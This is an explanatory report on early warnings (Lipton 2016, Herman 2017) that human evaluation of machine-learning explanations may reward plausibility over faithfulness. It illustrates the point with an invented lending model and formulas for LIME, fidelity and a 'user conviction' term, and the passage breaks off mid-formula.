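# Early warnings that human evaluation of model explanations rewards persuasion over accuracy (2016–2018)

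## How model explanations are made and tested

Explainable machine learning is the study of ways to show people how a machine-learning model arrives at its outputs. An explanation is a simple model, a picture or a text given to a person as an account of how a more complex model reached its output. One natural way to tell good explanations from bad ones is to ask people. Zachary Lipton (2016), Bernease Herman (2017), and Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, in *Explaining Explanations* (2018), warned that people may choose convincing explanations over accurate ones. The dispute is about how researchers build and score explanations.

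### Classifiers and their opacity

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as emails into spam or not spam, or loan applications into approve or refuse. In machine learning, engineers collect correctly labeled examples instead of writing the sorting rules by hand. A training procedure then adjusts the program's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs match most of the labels. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, trained an image classifier this way on 1.2 million pictures in 1,000 classes.

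People cannot read a trained model's parameters as reasons for its decisions. ResNet, a popular image classifier of the period, has about 50 million parameters and performs about 10 billion arithmetic operations on a single picture, according to Gilpin and colleagues. Someone could inspect every operation and still not know why the model classified a picture as a dog. Besides scale, *How the machine thinks*, an article on systems such as spam filters and credit scoring, lists deliberate secrecy by companies or states and the technical illiteracy of the public as obstacles to understanding. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, likewise uses "black box" for both a function too complicated for any human to comprehend and one that its owner keeps proprietary.

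Rudin's remedy is to build models that people can read directly. The methods below instead produce post-hoc explanations, meaning explanations of an opaque model made after training, without changing the model.

### An invented lender

In an invented example, a lender's model uses three facts about an applicant. It approves anyone who has a guarantor, or who has both high income and low debt, and refuses everyone else. The eight possible combinations of these facts are equally common. The lender will give customers a one-line explanation, and the two candidates are "the model approves if there is a guarantor" and "the model approves if income is high".

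| Guarantor | High income | Low debt | Model | Guarantor rule | Income rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | approve | approve | approve |
| yes | yes | no | approve | approve | approve |
| yes | no | yes | approve | approve | refuse |
| yes | no | no | approve | approve | refuse |
| no | yes | yes | approve | refuse | approve |
| no | yes | no | refuse | refuse | approve |
| no | no | yes | refuse | refuse | refuse |
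| no | no | no | refuse | refuse | refuse |

The guarantor rule matches the model in seven of eight cases. The income rule matches in five, which is no better than saying "the model always approves", since the model approves five of the eight. The rules are equally simple because each has one condition. But a customer who expects lenders to care about income will find the income rule more convincing, even though it matches the model less often.

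### Surrogate models

Each of those rules is a surrogate model, a simple model that imitates a complex one and serves as its explanation. A surrogate can cover all of a model's behaviour. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017) did this with decision trees, which are flowcharts of yes-or-no questions. Its trees copied the original models more closely than the trees of two older methods at every size compared. But a close copy of a complicated model tends to be complicated too. Gilpin and colleagues note that DeepRED, a method that turns neural networks into trees, produces trees that follow the network closely but can grow quite large.

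In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which explains one prediction at a time. LIME only needs to be able to run the model, so it works even when the model's internals are secret or complicated. It breaks the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a document or patches of similar pixels in a photograph. Then it makes thousands of altered copies, each with a random selection of parts missing, and runs the model on all of them. LIME fits a weighted sum to the results, with one weight for each part, and gives more influence to copies closer to the original. The parts with nonzero weights, usually a handful, are the explanation. For a model that predicts flu, the explanation might list "sneeze" and "headache" as evidence for the diagnosis and "no fatigue" as evidence against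 it.

In symbols, the explanation of an input x is

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

Here f is the original model, and f(x) is the probability it gives to the class in question. G is a family of simple models, such as weighted sums or decision trees, and g is one member of it. The term L measures misfit, the extent to which g departs from f near x, with πₓ setting how much each altered copy counts. Ω measures the complexity of g, for instance the depth of a tree or the number of weights that are not zero. "Argmin" picks the g for which the total is smallest. Ribeiro and colleagues compute the misfit as a sum of squared differences over the altered copies,

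L = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

where z is a copy in the form that the model accepts and z′ is the same copy as a list of parts present and absent. For Ω they use a plain cap: no penalty up to a chosen number of words or patches, and an infinite one beyond it.

The lender example shows the trade-off between the two terms. Misfit is the share of the eight applicants, counted equally, on which the explanation and the model disagree, and each condition adds a penalty c. Lower scores are better. The guarantor rule scores 1/8 + c and the income rule 3/8 + c, so the guarantor rule is better for any value of c. A full statement of the model has no misfit and three conditions, so it scores 3c. Every rule with two conditions disagrees with the model on at least one applicant, so none beats the guarantor rule. The guarantor rule is therefore the best explanation when c is between 1/16 and 1/4. Below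 that range the full statement scores lower, and above it "always approves" does. No human judge is involved. The reader's limits enter only through Ω, which the researcher sets.

People can mistake a local explanation for a general one. Among applicants with low debt and no guarantor, the lender's model approves exactly those with high income, so for this group the income rule is always right and the guarantor rule is right only half the time. A refused applicant from this group could receive the income rule as an accurate account of her case and wrongly take it for the lender's general policy. Ribeiro and colleagues say that a good fit near one input does not imply a good fit everywhere. They also admit that the choice of parts limits what LIME can express. For example, if a model labels photographs "retro" because of their sepia tone, no list of patches will convey that.

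A local explanation can reveal flaws that don't show up in an accuracy score. Ribeiro and colleagues, who also tested LIME on human subjects, examined a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. For one post, LIME returned words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", because the classifier had learned an accidental pattern in the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

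### Saliency maps

A saliency map is an overlay on the input, usually an image, that marks the parts with the most influence on the output. The version by Simonyan and colleagues calculates how fast the network's score for a class, such as "dog", would change with a small change in each pixel. Pixels with a large rate of change appear bright. The calculation needs a single backward pass through the network. The method is similar to LIME because the rates of change are the weights of a linear model that approximates the network near that image.

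Pixel-by-pixel maps tend to be noisy, and later methods smooth them. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes Grad-CAM, a widely used method. Grad-CAM takes the grids of intermediate values in a late layer of the network, weights each grid by its average effect on the class score, adds up the weighted grids and keeps the positive part. This produces a coarse heat map that can be stretched over the photograph.

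Rudin objects that a saliency map shows where the relevant pixels are but not what the network does with them. In her example, the map of evidence that a picture shows a Siberian husky looks essentially the same as the map for a transverse flute in the same picture. Someone who saw only the husky map would probably think it was a sensible explanation.

Some maps may hardly depend on the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the trained parameters of several networks with random numbers, layer by layer, which destroys what the network has learned, and compared the maps before and after. Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed. Maps from guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values on the way back through the network, did not change, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that uses neither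 a model nor training data. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) weakened the case against guided backpropagation. It found that the outcome of the tests depends on the task and the data, and that the method passed on tasks designed to control for this. Adebayo and colleagues' more general finding, that a map can look right when the network behind it has random parameters, does not depend on guided backpropagation. In maps from two other methods, the outline of a bird stayed visible after they had randomised many layers.

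### Fidelity, faithfulness and plausibility

Fidelity measures how well an explanation reproduces the model's outputs. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) calculates it like accuracy, but with the black box's output in place of the right answer. *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024) formally defines it for yes-or-no models as the number of cases where the explanation and the model agree divided by the total number of cases, as in the lender example above. When the output is a number, researchers measure closeness instead. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) uses the typical size of the error, and *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) uses the share of the variation in the model's predictions that the surrogate accounts for.

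An explanation can have high fidelity to a model and still be wrong about the world. *Faithful to What?* (2025) reports linear surrogates that closely matched a neural network but predicted real outcomes worse than the network did, and in some cases worse than a linear model trained directly on the data.

High fidelity also does not show that an explanation works the way the model does. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation represents the process by which the model reached its output. Suppose that the lender's applicants with guarantors are all under 25 and the others are all older. Then "the model approves if the applicant is under 25" also matches the model's decisions in seven cases out of eight, although the model never uses age. Rudin sees a real example in ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. ProPublica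 fitted a linear model that included race and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may well not depend on race, except through race's correlation with age and criminal history. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, proved that even an explanation with perfect fidelity, which agrees with the model on every case, can leave out the features that would make users reject the model, if other features carry the same information.

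Terminology varies. Ribeiro and colleagues write "locally faithful" for what this report calls local fidelity, and *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) uses "external fidelity" for matching predictions and "internal fidelity" for matching the decision process. Faithfulness to the decision process is also much harder to measure than fidelity, because somebody has to know what the process was. One option is to test explanations on models simple enough to read. Ribeiro and colleagues trained classifiers that used at most ten features for any one input, and LIME recovered more than 90% of the features that these classifiers used. Such a result may not carry over to a large network. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, still describes measuring faithfulness as an open problem, with conclusions that can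 vary across tasks and models.

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, regardless of whether the model was correct or the explanation faithful (*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, 2020). Researchers usually measure it by asking people, or by checking whether the explanation highlights the same words that human annotators marked. Jacovi and Goldberg drew the now standard contrast between plausibility and faithfulness in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), crediting it partly to Herman. They argue that human judgement of an explanation's quality can only measure plausibility, because people who understood the model well enough to check the explanation would not need one. They also expect every explanation to fail somewhere, since it is an approximation and loses information, so they want researchers to report degrees of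 faithfulness rather than a yes or no.

### Three kinds of test

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), Doshi-Velez and Kim argue for testing with people and sort evaluations by who takes part and what they do.

Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with real users on a real task. For example, doctors make diagnoses with the help of the explanations, and the researcher counts their errors. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing the result with how much human-written explanations would have helped. Such studies are slow and expensive, but they measure how well the system serves its purpose. They do not necessarily measure faithfulness, however. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and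 make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no people. The researcher picks a formal stand-in for interpretability, such as the depth of a tree or the number of features in a rule, and computes it. This takes little time or money, but the result is only as good as the stand-in, so Doshi-Velez and Kim would reserve the method mainly for kinds of model that human experiments have already validated. The lender's two rules have the same number of conditions, so the researcher also has to compute fidelity to separate them.

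Human-grounded evaluation, in which people (often lay people) do a simplified task, falls between these. Doshi-Velez and Kim propose three such tasks, and the lender's rules do better on some than on others.

In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and must predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. Someone who applies the guarantor rule to all eight applicants will be right seven times, and someone who applies the income rule will be right five times. People can make such predictions even from a picture or a text, so Jacovi and Goldberg treat the task as a way to measure fidelity where no program can do the matching. It cannot detect a rule that predicts well for the wrong reason, since the rule about applicants under 25 would also be right seven times.

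In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the output and must say what would have to change for the model to give a different one. The guarantor rule leads to correct advice for all three applicants the lender refuses, which is to find a guarantor. The income rule leads to correct advice only for the applicant with low income and low debt. A person using it would tell the applicant with low income and high debt to get a raise, which would not get her the loan, and would have no advice for the applicant with high income and high debt, who under that rule would already be approved.

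Binary forced choice is the easiest of the three to run. People see two explanations side by side and choose the one they find better. The task doesn't require them to compare either explanation with what the model does, and a customer who expects income to matter will choose the income rule.

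## Lipton's 2016 warning about plausible but misleading explanations

Zachary Lipton was a doctoral student at the University of California, San Diego, when he first wrote that explanations of models may mislead people. His article *The Myth of Model Interpretability* (2015), on the data-science website KDnuggets, mainly disputed the popular belief that people can understand simple statistical models but not neural networks. He refined it into an academic paper, *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, for a 2016 workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning, and revised the paper for a magazine in 2018. In 2015 he worried that explanations are too short to capture the models they describe, and by 2016 he also worried that people would tune explanations to please their audience.

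### The 2015 article

Lipton's example is a linear model that predicts diabetes from thousands of features of a patient by giving each one a weight and adding up the results. A program could turn the largest contributions into a sentence saying that the patient is at risk because of high sugar intake and a large body mass index, though frequent exercise lowers the risk a little. Lipton grants that such a sentence might give a reasonable picture of a model with few features. He doubts that it would for a model with a million features, as in genomics, where every feature may contribute a little evidence. If they all contributed equally, a sentence naming five of them would account for 0.0005% of the evidence.

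Large weights can also mislead. If a feature has a high weight but the same value for 95% of patients, it explains little about why the model's predictions differ between most patients. Weights also depend on the other features in the model. If engineers add blood glucose, a much better predictor, training will shift weight from sugar intake to glucose. Someone who read the weights as facts about diabetes might then conclude that sugar intake hardly matters.

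Lipton was even more doubtful about explaining truly complex models. Engineers often build such models because they cannot concisely state the pattern they are looking for, so he saw little reason to expect that a short summary could explain the result. The problem in all the cases in the KDnuggets article is compression, not an attempt to persuade anyone.

### Transparency and post-hoc explanation

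In the 2016 paper, Lipton split "interpretability" into transparency, which concerns how the model works, and post-hoc explanation, which concerns what else we can learn from the model and often leaves its workings unclear.

Lipton describes three levels of transparency. A whole model is transparent if a person can use the inputs and parameters to work through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. Its parts are transparent if each has an intuitive meaning, such as a decision tree branch labeled "diastolic blood pressure over 150". The training procedure is transparent if, for example, one can prove that it always reaches a single solution, as one can for linear models but not for modern neural networks. No family of models meets all these criteria automatically. He notes that a deep enough tree or a long enough list of rules may be less transparent than a compact neural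 network.

Lipton writes that if a model is transparent in one of these senses, researchers can show it directly, but those who offer a post-hoc explanation should state what it is for and give evidence that it does the job. He doesn't say why the two need different kinds of proof, but the invented lender illustrates one reason. Someone who reads the lender's full rule (a guarantor, or high income with low debt) is reading the model itself. She may think the rule unfair or apply it wrongly, but it cannot misdescribe the model. "The model approves if income is high" is a separate rule, which can sound right and still be false. Likewise, in the diabetes example, the weights are the model, and the sentence about them is an explanation that can be false.

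Transparency does not prevent every error, however. Lipton notes that the weight linking flu vaccination to flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. A reader could know that weight exactly and still draw the wrong conclusion about vaccines. Lipton's warning about post-hoc explanations concerns a different error, which is misunderstanding the model itself.

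### An explainer trained on human speech

Lipton's clearest illustration is a system with two models. The first chooses the moves in a game and is a reinforcement learner, a program that learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The second explains the strategy in words and is trained to maximise the likelihood of explanations that human players gave. Lipton writes that these explanations "may not faithfully describe the agent's decisions, however plausible they appear."

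His citation for this system, *Learning From Explanations Using Sentiment and Advice in RL* (Krening, Harrison and colleagues, 2017), does not fit. In that paper, people told a program how to play a Mario game ("jump on enemies"), and software sorted their sentences into advice and warnings, which the program used as a starting point for learning. The program did not explain anything itself. Lipton wrote of "a line of work", so he may have had a related project in mind. Two of the same researchers, Harrison and Riedl, worked on a system that does match his description. *Rationalization* (Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues, 2017) applied it to Frogger, an arcade game about crossing a road and a river.

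Ehsan and colleagues recorded 12 people thinking aloud as they played, which gave 225 pairs of a move and a spoken reason. From these they wrote a grammar that could generate similar sentences for any situation, and they trained a neural network on its output. The network receives the state of the game before the move, the move, and the state afterwards. Training of the kind Lipton describes then looks for the parameters θ that maximise

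Σ log p_θ(e | s₁, a, s₂)

where s₁ and s₂ are the two states, a is the move, e is the human-style explanation, and the sum runs over the training examples. The agent's method of choosing appears nowhere in this formula. Suppose that one agent steps left to avoid a car and another steps left through a quirk of its training. If the states match, the network will give both the same explanation, about the car.

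On test cases, the network's sentence matched the right rule of the grammar 69% to 80% of the time, depending on the map, against at most 20% for a baseline that always used the most common rule. This score, which Ehsan and colleagues call accuracy, measures agreement with the way people talk about such situations. They acknowledge that their explanations need not reflect the agent's true decision-making, though they should give some insight into what it is doing, and that users who need more accuracy may need other techniques as well. The follow-up, *Automated Rationale Generation* (2019), kept this definition and trained a generator that works with any type of agent whose states and actions it can receive.

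They also asked 53 adults to rank three robots that moved identically but expressed themselves differently. One gave the human-style explanations, another announced its moves ("I will move right"), and the third displayed numerical values. Participants most often ranked the explaining robot first and the numerical robot last. The most common reason they gave for their first choice was its ability to explain itself, and one wrote of getting into its "mind".

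This is close to what Lipton feared, but it doesn't show that people prefer a false explanation to a true one. No robot gave a faithful explanation in ordinary language, and the numbers, arguably the closest to a faithful explanation, may have ranked lower because of their format. Participants also couldn't check any explanation against the agent's reasons, so they could not have penalised one for being unfaithful.

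Lipton remarks that people's decisions and their explanations of those decisions may come from separate processes, and he sees human self-explanation as a source of concern. Ehsan and colleagues observe that people under pressure make up plausible reasons on the spot, and that listeners accept these as some insight into another mind. They see this as a reason to build machines that do the same.

A text explanation can be more closely tied to the model. Lipton also describes a recommender system by McAuley and Leskovec that learns to predict product ratings and model the words of product reviews at the same time. The numbers that represent a product in the rating model also determine the mix of topics in its reviews, so the explanatory words come from quantities used in the predictions. Lipton cautions, however, that other researchers had questioned the practice of interpreting a topic by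 its most prominent words.

### Explanations that appease

The 2016 paper also discusses the "right to explanation" that commentators saw in new European Union rules on automated decisions. Lipton asked, without answering, how anyone could prove such an explanation correct and not "merely appeasing". He also complained that published work hardly addressed contestability, a person's ability to challenge a decision. Contestability depends on correct explanations, because a refused applicant who wants to overturn a decision needs to know its actual premises to find a false one. If an explanation merely satisfies her, she may drop her complaint without learning anything she could dispute.

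Lipton gives his general warning in section 4.4, "Post-hoc interpretations can potentially mislead". He cautions against blindly embracing post-hoc explanation, "especially when optimized to placate subjective demands". In such cases one might, "deliberately or not", optimise an algorithm to present misleading but plausible explanations.

Optimising an algorithm means adjusting it until some score is as high as possible. If the score is people's approval, accuracy helps only as far as people notice and reward it. A lender could exploit this deliberately by choosing whichever wording drew the fewest complaints. But a research team could also produce misleading explanations unintentionally, by trying ten explanation methods on volunteers and keeping the one they liked best. Lipton gives neither example, but they show why "or not" matters, since on this account honest intentions don't prevent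 misleading explanations.

Lipton's discussion of trust suggests where subjective demands come from. He argues that if trust means confidence that a model will perform well, a sufficiently accurate model should be trustworthy without any explanation. But trust may also be a feeling, and a person may be more at ease with a model she understands, even if understanding it serves no obvious purpose. An explanation could put her at ease whether or not it was true.

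Lipton then compares such explanations with the reasons institutions give for hiring and college admissions decisions. Institutions cite virtues such as leadership or originality, but according to the journalists and social scientists he mentions, these reasons often disguise racial or gender discrimination. He cites only a 2014 *New York Times* article by Yascha Mounk on whether Harvard was unfair to Asian-Americans, which is thin support for so broad a claim.

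"Leadership" is a convincing reason for an admissions decision because colleges ought to value it, and it is vague enough that a rejected applicant can't easily prove she had more of it than someone admitted. Each stated reason is acceptable on its own, so an investigator would have to compare the outcomes of similar applicants from different groups to expose the bias. Likewise, a reader who judges a model's explanation by whether it sounds like a good reason learns little about whether it describes what produced the model's output. Unlike an admissions officer, who may know the real reason and hide it, the Frogger network had no access to the agent's reasons. Lipton worried that machine learning researchers, in their rush to win acceptance and imitate human intelligence, would reproduce the human habit of giving plausible but misleading reasons "at scale".

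### The limits of the claim

Lipton reported no experiment and hedged his claims with "can", "may" and "might". He did not estimate how often plausible explanations are false or how often people believe the false ones. In section 4.4 he did not single out studies with human judges, and the "subjective demands" could be those of customers, doctors or regulators.

Lipton did not reject post-hoc explanation. It lets engineers keep an accurate but opaque model, and it can inform people without revealing how the model works, as when a diagnostic system supports its conclusion by citing similar past cases. He thought neural networks had an advantage for some explanations of this kind because they learn rich internal representations that researchers can visualize or describe in words.

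Lipton was also wary of demands for transparent models. Doctors might trust a transparent model sooner, he wrote, but if it predicts less well, building their trust could conflict with the longer-term goal of better health care. He thought that before giving up predictive power, researchers should check that they have a good reason to want transparency and are not just yielding to "institutional biases against new methods". Because on his view people can also ask for transparency for reasons that have little to do with accuracy, his warning does not directly support Rudin's remedy of replacing black boxes with readable models.

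### The 2018 version

*Communications of the ACM*, a computer science magazine, published Lipton's *The mythos of model interpretability* in October 2018. Its central warning is nearly identical to the one in the March 2017 revision of the workshop paper. "We caution against blindly embracing" became "Beware of blindly embracing", but the article keeps the admissions analogy and the phrase "deliberately or not". It omits the question about "merely appeasing" explanations but still briefly mentions the right to explanation.

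Lipton also complains that nobody has settled what would make a text explanation correct, and notes that he has discussed only the form of such explanations. He writes that researchers had "dodged the issue", sometimes by treating it as subjective and "asking people what they prefer". He makes the same complaint about visualisations, which people discuss in terms of form and appeal without a rigorous standard of correctness. He also asks who is to say which settings are right for LIME, which fits a simple model around one prediction, when there is no precise objective.

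These additions connect the warning more closely to human evaluation. In 2016 Lipton described what might happen if someone optimised explanations for approval. In 2018 he said that some researchers were already using preference in place of a standard of correctness. Herman had drawn on Lipton's paper in 2017 to question human evaluation directly.

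## Herman's 2017 distinction between descriptive and persuasive explanations

Lipton worried that people would tune explanations to please an audience. In *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* (2017), Bernease Herman argued that researchers may do this without noticing when they test explanations on people. Herman, a data scientist at the University of Washington, presented this short position paper at a symposium on interpretable machine learning at NIPS 2017, a major machine-learning conference. The paper offers a set of definitions and two suggestions for research, but no experiment.

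Herman starts from three common reasons for wanting explanations: transparency, users' trust and human comprehension. Researchers run tests with people to support all three, but what helps one can harm another. A user may trust an explanation, and feel that she understands the model, because the explanation matches her existing beliefs. If the explanation matches them only by misdescribing the model, it makes the model less transparent but may still do well in the test.

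### The definitions

Herman calls the form of an explanation, such as a decision tree or a weighted sum of features, its vehicle. An explanation strategy is a way of choosing an explanation within that form, and it can be descriptive or persuasive. A descriptive explanation has the greatest fidelity that the vehicle allows, while a persuasive one gives up some fidelity to suit the user's preferences, knowledge or abilities. Of the invented lender's two one-line rules, the guarantor rule is descriptive, and the income rule is persuasive if the lender picks it because customers expect it.

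Herman's definition of a persuasive explanation does not require any intent to deceive. If a hospital cuts a flowchart from twenty questions to five so that nurses can use it in an emergency, and the short version copies the model less closely, the short version is a persuasive explanation in Herman's sense. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2024), in *Properties and Challenges of LLM-Generated Explanations*, summarise the purposes neutrally, saying that descriptive explanations serve transparency and persuasive ones build trust and understanding in the user.

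Herman gives the example of cutting a decision tree from depth 40 to depth 10, and counts this as persuasive. A tree's depth is the number of questions on its longest path, so a tree of depth 40 can have over a trillion end points, while a tree of depth 10 has at most 1,024. The smaller tree is far easier to follow but will usually copy the model less closely.

This example conflicts with the definitions, because Herman also allows a vehicle to include a limit on depth. If the vehicle is "trees of depth 10 or less", the best-fitting tree of depth 10 is descriptive. Suppose that one research team sets this limit at the start and finds that tree. Another team fits a tree of depth 40, learns that users cannot follow it, and replaces it with the same tree the first team found. By Herman's definitions, the first team's explanation is descriptive and the second team's is persuasive, even though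 users see the same tree. The label depends on the researchers' intentions, which cannot be determined from the explanation.

Herman's distinction works better for comparing explanations of the same size. A reader can see from the number of levels in a decision tree that it must leave things out, but an explanation that replaces a true but surprising reason with a false but expected one is no shorter, so she cannot tell that anything has changed. Comparing explanations under the same limits exposes this kind of substitution, which a panel of judges is least likely to catch.

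Herman defines a descriptive explanation by fidelity alone, so it can still be misleading. Lakkaraju and Bastani later described misleading explanations with perfect fidelity, which would count as descriptive.

### How scores could shape a field

Herman starts from a mismatch between how researchers build explanation methods and how they test them. LIME's formula, for example, rewards fit and simplicity but includes nothing about what a particular person believes. Researchers then ask people to score the explanations, and people's expectations, tastes and mental limits affect their scores. Two explanations with the same fidelity and complexity can therefore get different scores. Herman calls the traits of human judges that raise a score without making the explanation more accurate "implicit human cognitive bias", which is implicit because nobody wrote it into the method.

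Scores then affect which methods survive. Conferences publish the methods that score well, other researchers imitate them and try to beat their scores, and methods that score badly disappear. After several rounds, the surviving methods share whatever the judges liked, some of which may have nothing to do with the models. Lipton wrote about optimising an algorithm, but on Herman's account the research community can also optimise for what judges like through its choice of methods.

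How far this would go depends on quantities that Herman does not estimate. In an invented example, a method's human score is the sum of its fidelity and its appeal, measured on the same scale. Both follow a bell curve, and methods differ twice as much in appeal as in fidelity. If fidelity and appeal are unrelated, the share of a method's lead over the average that comes from fidelity is, on average,

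σ_F² / (σ_F² + σ_A²) = 1 / (1 + 4) = 1/5

where σ_F and σ_A are the standard deviations of fidelity and appeal. A method that beats the average by ten points owes about two of them to fidelity and eight to appeal. Researchers who took the score as a measure of accuracy would overestimate their progress fivefold, but they would still be making some.

Selection reduces fidelity only if the two qualities conflict. In the example, the gain in fidelity vanishes when the correlation between them reaches −0.5, and it becomes a loss when the correlation is more strongly negative. Herman's threat to transparency therefore depends on such a conflict, since explanations can drift towards what judges like without becoming less accurate. A conflict is plausible for short explanations, where including an expected reason leaves less room for the real one, but it needs evidence.

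Herman argues that people's scores for explanations may depend on their cognition and preferences, and that if they do, optimising for those scores could build the bias into explanations and keep it there. Herman neither presents nor claims to have data on how much expectations change scores, or on whether explanation methods had drifted in this way.

### Do people do the scoring?

The argument also holds only if people's scores affect which explanation methods are selected, and they can't have much effect if people never score most methods. Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers with keywords related to explainability and interpretability. Only 253 contained terms suggesting that people had helped to evaluate a technique, and 128 of those, or 0.7% of all the papers, reported a human study of some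 form.

This weakens Herman's premise but does not refute it. Some of the 18,254 papers may not propose an explanation method, so 0.7% probably understates the share of methods tested on people. A few tests could also matter a great deal if they cover widely copied methods. Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on people, and *Reviewing the Need for Explainable Artificial Intelligence (xAI)* (Gerlings, Shollo and Constantiou, 2020) lists LIME among the most popular methods. Suh and colleagues regard the shortage of human studies as a failure of rigour and call for more. If researchers follow that advice, Herman's premise will become truer than it was in 2017.

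Few papers include tests on people, but Herman's wording makes it hard to say how much this weakens the argument. Herman warns about "functional" metrics, a term that sometimes refers to tests on people and sometimes to tests without them, as in Doshi-Velez and Kim's "functionally-grounded" evaluation, which relies on computed proxies. If Herman means tests on people, the argument covers only the few papers that include them.

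If Herman's argument is about computed stand-ins, it covers much more research, but it needs an account of how human bias gets into a calculation. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest one way this could happen. They observe that tests in real applications and computed stand-ins both rely largely on a notion of "you'll know it when you see it", and they want experiments with people to validate a stand-in before researchers rely on it. Suppose the people in such an experiment preferred shallow decision trees partly because they look tidy. Every researcher who later minimised depth would inherit that preference without testing anyone. This example fits Herman's worry that metrics could perpetuate a bias.

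Herman also criticises a more ambitious proposal by Doshi-Velez and Kim. They imagine a large table with a row for each real-world task and a column for each method. A cell might record how well a decision tree with a depth below four helped doctors to identify pneumonia in American patients under 30. A program could then look for a few hidden factors behind the results, much as a film recommender infers tastes from ratings. Doshi-Velez and Kim hope these factors would reveal what makes an explanation interpretable.

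On Herman's argument, a hidden factor is hard to interpret because each cell records how an explanation and its users performed together. The factor could be a property of the explanations, of the users or of the match between them. Doshi-Velez and Kim do expect users to matter, and their guesses about the factors include time pressure and expertise, but researchers would willingly design for both of these. A tendency to do better with explanations that confirm one's opinions could show up in the table in the same way, and a researcher could not tell from the numbers alone which of these a factor stood for.

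### Two remedies

Both of Herman's suggestions aim to separate an explanation's properties from its users' traits, so that researchers keep control over how much accuracy they trade for ease of understanding. Herman does not ask researchers to stop testing explanations on people.

One suggestion is to separate the descriptive task from the persuasive one. A researcher would first produce the most faithful explanation possible in the chosen form, without considering the user, and only then adapt it to the user. Computing fidelity after each step would show how much the adaptation reduced it. If a tree of depth 40 agreed with the model on 96% of cases and its shortened version on 88%, the researcher could report that making the tree readable had lowered fidelity by eight percentage points. This also resolves the ambiguity in the tree example, since everyone can see which tree came first and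 what the cut removed.

The other suggestion is to put the user's traits into the objective, the formula that the method minimises when it searches for an explanation. Herman gives an example called "user conviction":

C × (user's expectation − explanation's prediction)²

The term is large when the explanation predicts something other than what the user expects, so minimising it moves the explanation towards the user's expectations, and the weight C sets how strongly. Herman gives only this term. To show how it would work, the illustration below adds it to a squared error between the explanation and the model, similar to the one in LIME, but the sum is not Herman's own formula.

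total = (m − e)² + C(u − e)²

Here m is the model's output, u is the user's expectation and e is the explanation's prediction. Suppose that a model gives a patient a probability of 0.8 of returning to hospital within a month, and that her doctor expects 0.2. Setting the derivative with respect to e to zero gives the best explanation:

e = (m + Cu) / (1 + C)

With C = 0, the explanation gives 0.8, the same as the model. With C = 0.5, it gives (0.8 + 0.1) / 1.5 = 0.6, for a total of 0.12, compared with 0.18 for an explanation that reports the model's output correctly. With C = 1, it gives 0.5, and with any higher value of C it indicates that the patient will probably not return, the opposite of the model's prediction.

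Rearranging the formula shows who gets the least accurate explanations:

e − m = (C / (1 + C)) × (u − m)

The explanation's error is a fixed fraction of the user's error about the model, which is one third when C = 0.5. The explanation is therefore accurate for a doctor who already expects 0.8, whatever the value of C, and most distorted for a doctor who badly misjudges the model and so needs the explanation most. The formula also does not depend on whether the doctor or the model is right about the patient. If the doctor's 0.2 is a better estimate than the model's 0.8, an explanation that gives 0.6 hides part of the model's mistake from the person best placed to notice it.

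The advantage of this remedy for bias is that researchers can publish C, lower it or set it to zero. Choosing methods by their human ratings can have the same effect as a positive C, but nobody has chosen the value or can look it up.

Herman concedes that the proposals have drawbacks, and the examples show some of them. A tree of depth 40 may be too large for anyone to check, so most people would see only the adapted version. Pruning a large tree may not produce the best small tree, so working in two steps can lose more fidelity than searching for a small tree directly. The user-conviction term requires someone to find out what each user expects in each case, and those expectations will change as users read explanations. A company that wanted to tell its customers what they hoped to hear would also find the formula as useful as a careful researcher would.

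In *Integrating Prior Knowledge in Post-hoc Explanations*, Jeyasothy, Laugel and colleagues (2022) developed a method that resembles the second suggestion but avoids its worst effect. The method produces counterfactual explanations, which state a change to the input that would change the output. It adds a term for the user's knowledge to the usual penalty for a poor explanation. For a patient at risk of diabetes, a standard method might suggest lowering blood sugar by 0.5 g/L and eating 50 g more carbohydrate. If the patient thinks in terms of exercise and weight, their method would favour an explanation such as running 30 minutes longer and losing 2 kg.

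The method looks for the changed input with the lowest cost:

cost = (sum of squared changes to all features) + λ × (sum of squared changes to unfamiliar features)

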